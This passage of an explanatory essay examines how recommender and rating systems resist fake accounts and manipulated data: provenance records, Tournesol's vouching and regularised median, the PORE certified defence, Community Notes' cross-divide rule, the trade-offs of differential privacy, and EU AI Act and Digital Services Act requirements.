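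Provenance records extend the idea to an item's whole history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard under which cameras and editing programs can attach signed notes about when they recorded a video and how they changed it. The notes can show which camera recorded a clip, but not whether the interview it filmed was staged. They are also easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads a copy to a site that strips them out, so a missing record is weak evidence that a video is fake.

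Provenance records can also show when several reports share one source, like the twenty favourable reviews that all passed through one doubtful website. The reviews themselves might not reveal this.

### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

The volunteer project Tournesol tries to deal with people who lie, and with people who open many accounts to lie more often. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) start from the position that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". They want to build a large public database of judgments about which videos recommenders should promote. The project's open-source software, Solidago, processes these judgments in several steps.

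The project first decides how much each account's vote should count. Contributors can confirm an email address from a domain on a list that the project maintains by hand, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Swiss university EPFL. A domain qualifies if it seems unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts with it. Gmail does not qualify, because anybody can open many addresses there, and neither do personal domains. Hoang and colleagues also worry that hackers could take over an honest owner's domain.

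People without such an address can gain voting rights if other contributors vouch that they are real and use only one account. The danger is that fake accounts will vouch for each other. A simplified rule, invented here, shows how software can contain this. Let every account pass on at most 80 percent of its own trust, divided among those it vouches for. A ring of fake accounts that nobody outside vouches for then has no trust to pass around. If one careless contributor with a trust of 1 vouches for a member of the ring, that member receives 0.8, the next can receive 0.64, and so on. The ring's total is at most

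0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

A million fake accounts would have to share those 4 units. The attackers could get more only by deceiving or bribing more genuine contributors, which costs much more than opening accounts.

Contributors then compare pairs of videos they have watched. In the 2021 version, they moved a slider between 0 (the left video is far better) and 100 (the right video is far better). Everyone saw the question of which video should be "largely recommended", and contributors could choose to compare the videos on nine other qualities, such as reliability and clarity. They could also rate their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3. The project chose comparisons because people use star ratings differently. A mathematics video with very strict raters may get fewer stars for reliability than a sloppy video with lenient ones.

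A generalised form of the Bradley-Terry model converts each contributor's comparisons into personal scores. It takes into account how far the contributor moved the slider and guarantees that reporting a stronger preference for a video never lowers that video's personal score. Many other methods of learning from comparisons, including common ones for language models, lack this guarantee.

Personal scores from different people are still not comparable. In *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, Hoang (2023) jokes that Parisian reviewers complain about everything and reviewers from Marseille exaggerate. Solidago uses videos that several people have scored to estimate how much to stretch and shift each person's scores. Suppose Anna gives the doctor's talk 2 and the health agency's clip 1, while Boris gives them 12 and 7. The gap between the two videos is five times as large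 for Boris, so Solidago divides his scores by 5, which gives 2.4 and 1.4, and then subtracts 0.4 to match Anna's. If Boris gave a third video 17, it would be 3 on her scale.

A dishonest contributor could try to distort other people's scales in this step, so the software combines many such comparisons in a way that limits each person's effect. Hoang presents a theorem that this limit is compatible with fair scaling. The method recovers voters' shared preferences if they all have the same underlying preferences, each pair of voters has scored at least two of the same videos, and enough voters have scored each video. These conditions are hard to meet on a site with as many videos as YouTube, where two volunteers may have watched nothing in common. The theorem also doesn't define the right answer when people disagree.

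### The regularised median

The last step combines the scaled scores into one score per video. Taking the median stops voters from gaining influence by exaggerating, but Hoang points out that most items on the web have no reviews, and that if the only voter is malicious, the median is that voter's score. The promoters of a new film could set its score with one account by rating it first.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes a quadratically regularised median to prevent this. If the contributors' scores for a video are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its overall score is the *z* that minimises

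*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of |*z* − *x*| over all contributors

The first term works like a spring that pulls the score towards 0, the default, and pulls harder the further away it is. Each contributor pulls towards their own score with a constant force of 1. If *k* accounts all give a video 10, the forces balance where *z*/*L* = *k*. The overall score is therefore *kL*, until it reaches 10 and stops. With *L* at 0.1:

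| Accounts giving the video 10 | Plain median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

A video with little data thus stays close to the default, even if everyone who has rated it is enthusiastic. The earlier shrinkage formula has a similar effect on honest ratings, but exaggerated ratings can distort it. If one account reports a million, shrinkage towards 0 with a prior equivalent to eleven ratings gives a score of about 83,000, while the regularised median gives 0.1.

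The limit holds for any set of scores. At the old minimum, the forces from the spring and the existing contributors cancel. As the score moves away from that point, the net force pulling it back grows by at least 1/*L* per unit of distance. A new contributor pulls with a force of at most 1, so they can't move the score further than *L*. *Robust Sparse Voting* proves this property using the same two facts.

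Now suppose 30 fake accounts give the cover-up film 10 and 20 honest contributors give it −10. The plain median is 10, while the regularised median is 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1. If 200 honest people have rated the film, the score is −10 with or without the fake accounts. The method protects videos with few ratings by giving those ratings little weight, and it protects videos with many honest ratings because the honest contributors outnumber the attackers. It can't protect a video rated only by a hundred fake accounts with full voting rights.

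*L* determines how much each vote can change a video's score. Moving an unrated video by one point takes ten full votes when *L* is 0.1 and one when *L* is 1, whether the votes come from promoters or sincere viewers. A low value therefore slows promoters, but it also delays recognition for a good video in a small language, which may never get a hundred raters.

Tournesol's deployed version replaces the median with a 20 percent quantile, the value that a fifth of the votes fall below. A vote below the current score therefore counts four times as much as one above it. If 20 honest critics give the film −10, the promoters need more than 80 fully trusted accounts to lift it above 0. The same rule also lets 25 hostile accounts cancel the votes of 100 people who sincerely admire the doctor's talk, so it prioritises keeping doubtful videos down over getting good ones seen.

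These proofs concern how far accounts can move a score. They don't show that people who follow the scores become better informed. The project is also small compared with the services it is meant to influence. The extension that shows Tournesol recommendations on YouTube's home page had 1,707 Firefox users in May 2026. That figure is only a rough indication of the project's reach, because people can install the extension without comparing videos, and others contribute without it.

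### A guarantee for an ordinary recommender

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) protects a recommender that learns from ordinary ratings, whereas Tournesol asks people to do something new. The method trains many small recommenders, each on the ratings of a randomly chosen group of users. It then shows each user the items that the largest number of them suggest for that user.

This helps because a small group often contains no fake users. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are fake, and consider groups made up of the woman and 49 others. About 61 percent of these groups contain no fake account, so the attackers can influence at most 39 percent of the votes. Suppose also that without an attack, 90 percent of groups would recommend the doctor's talk to her and 10 percent would recommend the film. In the worst case, the talk keeps 0.9 × 0.61, or 55 percent of the votes, and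 the film gets 0.1 × 0.61 + 0.39, or 45 percent. The talk therefore still wins, whatever ratings the fake users give.

If 200 of the accounts were fake, only 37 percent of the groups would be clean, and this argument would provide no guarantee. Larger groups would cause the same problem. With 100 fake accounts and groups of 500, fewer than 1 percent would be clean. Smaller groups are safer, but training on fewer people makes a recommender worse at predicting what its users like.

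Jia and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the system would recommend *N* items to a user without an attack. With up to *e* fake users, it will still recommend at least *r* of those items, and the method calculates *r* for each user. The guarantee holds even against attackers who know all the genuine ratings and every detail of the algorithm. Using every possible group would take far too long, so the method trains a limited number of small recommenders and allows for the resulting uncertainty. On three sets of film ratings, its recommendations without an attack were about as good as a standard recommender's. It also gave substantially stronger guarantees than a defence adapted from systems that sort items into categories.

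The theorem covers attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, but promoters of the vaccine film want only one place on the page. If the system guarantees that nine of the woman's ten recommendations will survive, the film could still take the tenth. The platform must also know roughly how many fake users it has, and the proof assumes that genuine users' ratings stay the same, so it doesn't cover attackers who take over real people's accounts. Finally, *PORE* preserves recommendations the system would have made without the attack, so if genuine viewers' clicks already put the film near the top, it will stay there.

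### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a feature of X, takes a different approach to dishonest or one-sided raters. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In its simplest form, the published algorithm predicts each rating as

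predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*(rater) is how generous a rater is, and *f*(rater) is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement among raters. The software estimates these positions from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. *f*(note) measures how strongly a note appeals to one side, and *i*(note) measures the appeal that this doesn't explain. X shows a note only if its *i*(note) is high.

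Suppose that 90 raters come from one side, with *f* = 1, and ten from the other, with *f* = −1. All 90 call note A helpful, which counts as 1, and the other ten call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. Leaving out *μ* and the raters' generosity, the formula fits these ratings exactly if *i* and *f* are both 0.5 for this note. Note B gets favourable ratings from 70 percent of each side, so its *i* is 0.7 and its *f* is 0. Note B therefore scores higher, although 90 people liked A and only 70 liked B. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings, much as the regularised median does.)

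A thousand new accounts that all behave alike gain an attacker little under this rule, because they look like one side. *PORE* limits the damage from a small number of fake users whatever they do, while under Community Notes even a large crowd can't get a note shown if it is all on one side. But patient attackers can give their accounts a history on both sides. Blocking a note is also easier than getting one shown, because it only requires withholding one side's approval. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found in simulations that if 5 to 20 percent of raters were bad, they could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

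Opponents can share a mistake, so their agreement does not prove accuracy. Still, Allen and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccination and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely accurate, though only about half cited highly credible sources.

Coverage and speed are much weaker. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025), a research organisation, analysed about 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent never reached the public. This overstates the failure rate, because many notes are poor, duplicate others or argue that a post needs no correction. The average wait for notes that X did show fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks in 2025.

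In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how much such waits weaken a note's effect. They compared posts that received a note with a weighted combination of similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46 percent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole life. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposting would have happened before the note arrived. A note that takes two weeks would also come too late for the woman, whose appointment is next week.

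### What privacy costs

All these methods work better with more information about the people who supply the data. Tournesol asks contributors for their degrees, expertise and demographic details, and it records how long they take to answer and how they move the slider. Someone's preferences among vaccine videos may also reveal their politics or health. Hoang and colleagues let contributors keep their judgments of any video private, in which case only Tournesol's server has them. Private judgments still affect the public scores, so outsiders have to trust the project about that part of the data.

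Differential privacy provides a stronger guarantee, that any result would be almost as likely if one person's data were different. Formally, changing one person's data may multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. One way to achieve this is for each person's phone to falsify some answers before sending them. For example, when the platform asks whether viewers distrust vaccines, each phone could reverse the true answer with probability *q*. These reversals act like raters' random slips, so the platform can correct for them in the same way.

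With *q* at 0.25, a recorded "yes" is only three times as likely from someone who distrusts vaccines as from someone who doesn't, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. When opinion is evenly split, the platform needs four times as many answers as it would without randomization to reach the same accuracy. With *q* at 0.475, ε is about 0.1 and the platform needs 400 times as many.

This protection makes dishonest contributors more powerful, because the correction that recovers the honest answers also magnifies the false ones. Suppose that 20 percent of honest viewers distrust vaccines, and that fake accounts, making up 5 percent of the total, always send "yes". Without privacy protection, the platform would estimate that 24 percent of viewers distrust vaccines. The estimate would be 26.5 percent with *q* at 0.25, and 71.5 percent with *q* at 0.475. A platform with many fake accounts should therefore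 be very wary of strong privacy of this kind.

The alternative is for a trusted organisation to collect the true answers and add noise only to the totals it publishes. With ε at 0.1, a standard method adds an error of about 14 people to a count. That hardly matters in a count of 100,000 viewers, but it would be too large for a count of 20 people with a rare disease. The organisation can also inspect individual accounts for signs of fraud. But people have to trust it not to leak or misuse their answers, and each additional total it publishes reduces their privacy further.

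Neither version prevents all harm. If a study shows that a group distrusts vaccines, a campaign can target everyone in that group, including people who were not in the study.

### Who takes part and who decides

Hoang and colleagues admit that checking email domains "excludes most potential contributors from participating". It favours people who work or study at recognised institutions, and vouching favours their acquaintances. Hoang and colleagues saw no reliable way at the time to prove on a large scale that each account belongs to a separate person. Governments could issue digital credentials that prove this without revealing a name, but that would shift the power to exclude people to the issuers. People could also still lend or sell their credentials.

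Even if every contributor is honest, volunteers may differ from everyone else. By Meng's formula, even a slight correlation between people's opinions and their willingness to volunteer can make estimates much less accurate. Robust aggregation can't correct this, because it limits the effect of a minority whose scores differ from the rest, and here most contributors are unrepresentative.

The platform could weight the volunteers by age, education and region, but the vaccination surveys remained badly wrong after such weighting. It could also invite people at random and pay them. That would bring in people without an institutional email address and make attacks harder, because attackers couldn't choose to join. It would cost more than accepting volunteers, and some people would refuse. A sensible compromise might be to let volunteers judge many videos and have a paid random panel check the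 most important ones, such as those that come up in searches about vaccines.

Someone also has to decide what contributors judge. Tournesol's organisers wrote its ten criteria, and they expect most contributors to go by the criteria's names instead of reading the full descriptions. Two people may agree that a vaccine video is accurate but disagree about whether to recommend it widely, because they differ over whether it is worth anyone's time. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang argues that even people who don't use social media have a stake in what recommenders distribute to others. That is a good reason to consult the public about what deserves attention, but a weaker reason to let a public vote settle whether a manufacturer hid deaths, since a few doctors with access to the trial records would know more about that than thousands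 of viewers.

Giving experts more votes on factual matters would require deciding who counts as an expert. Contributors can report their qualifications to Tournesol, but Hoang lists robust voting of this kind among the project's unsolved challenges. An open list of experts, with published reasons for each verdict and a way to appeal, would at least let outsiders see who made the decision.

### What European law requires

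The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct legal rules on data quality for AI. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Providers must document the data's origin and preparation, look for gaps and for biases that could harm people, and state what they assume the data measure. Stating this assumption could expose a poor proxy, such as using past medical costs to measure medical need. Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, where appropriate.

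The rules apply only to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include programs that decide for a public authority who qualifies for health services and systems that target job advertisements, but not recommenders that rank videos about vaccines. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to include the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

Even covered systems have more time than the Act first gave them. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

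Article 10 also doesn't apply to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, unless a company builds one into a high-risk system. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, including where their training data came from, and publish a summary of that data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The published summary may help outsiders notice that a model was trained on a propaganda site, but the Act sets no accuracy standard for the data.

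Video platforms come under another law, the Digital Services Act. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their recommenders pose, including to public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover manipulation through fake accounts. These platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Platforms can largely choose their own methods, so the law doesn't require random samples, signed records or robust aggregation.

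EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This duty concerns the information recorded about a person. If the log correctly shows that the woman watched 25 minutes of the film, the record is accurate, even if a recommender wrongly infers from it that the film was good for her.
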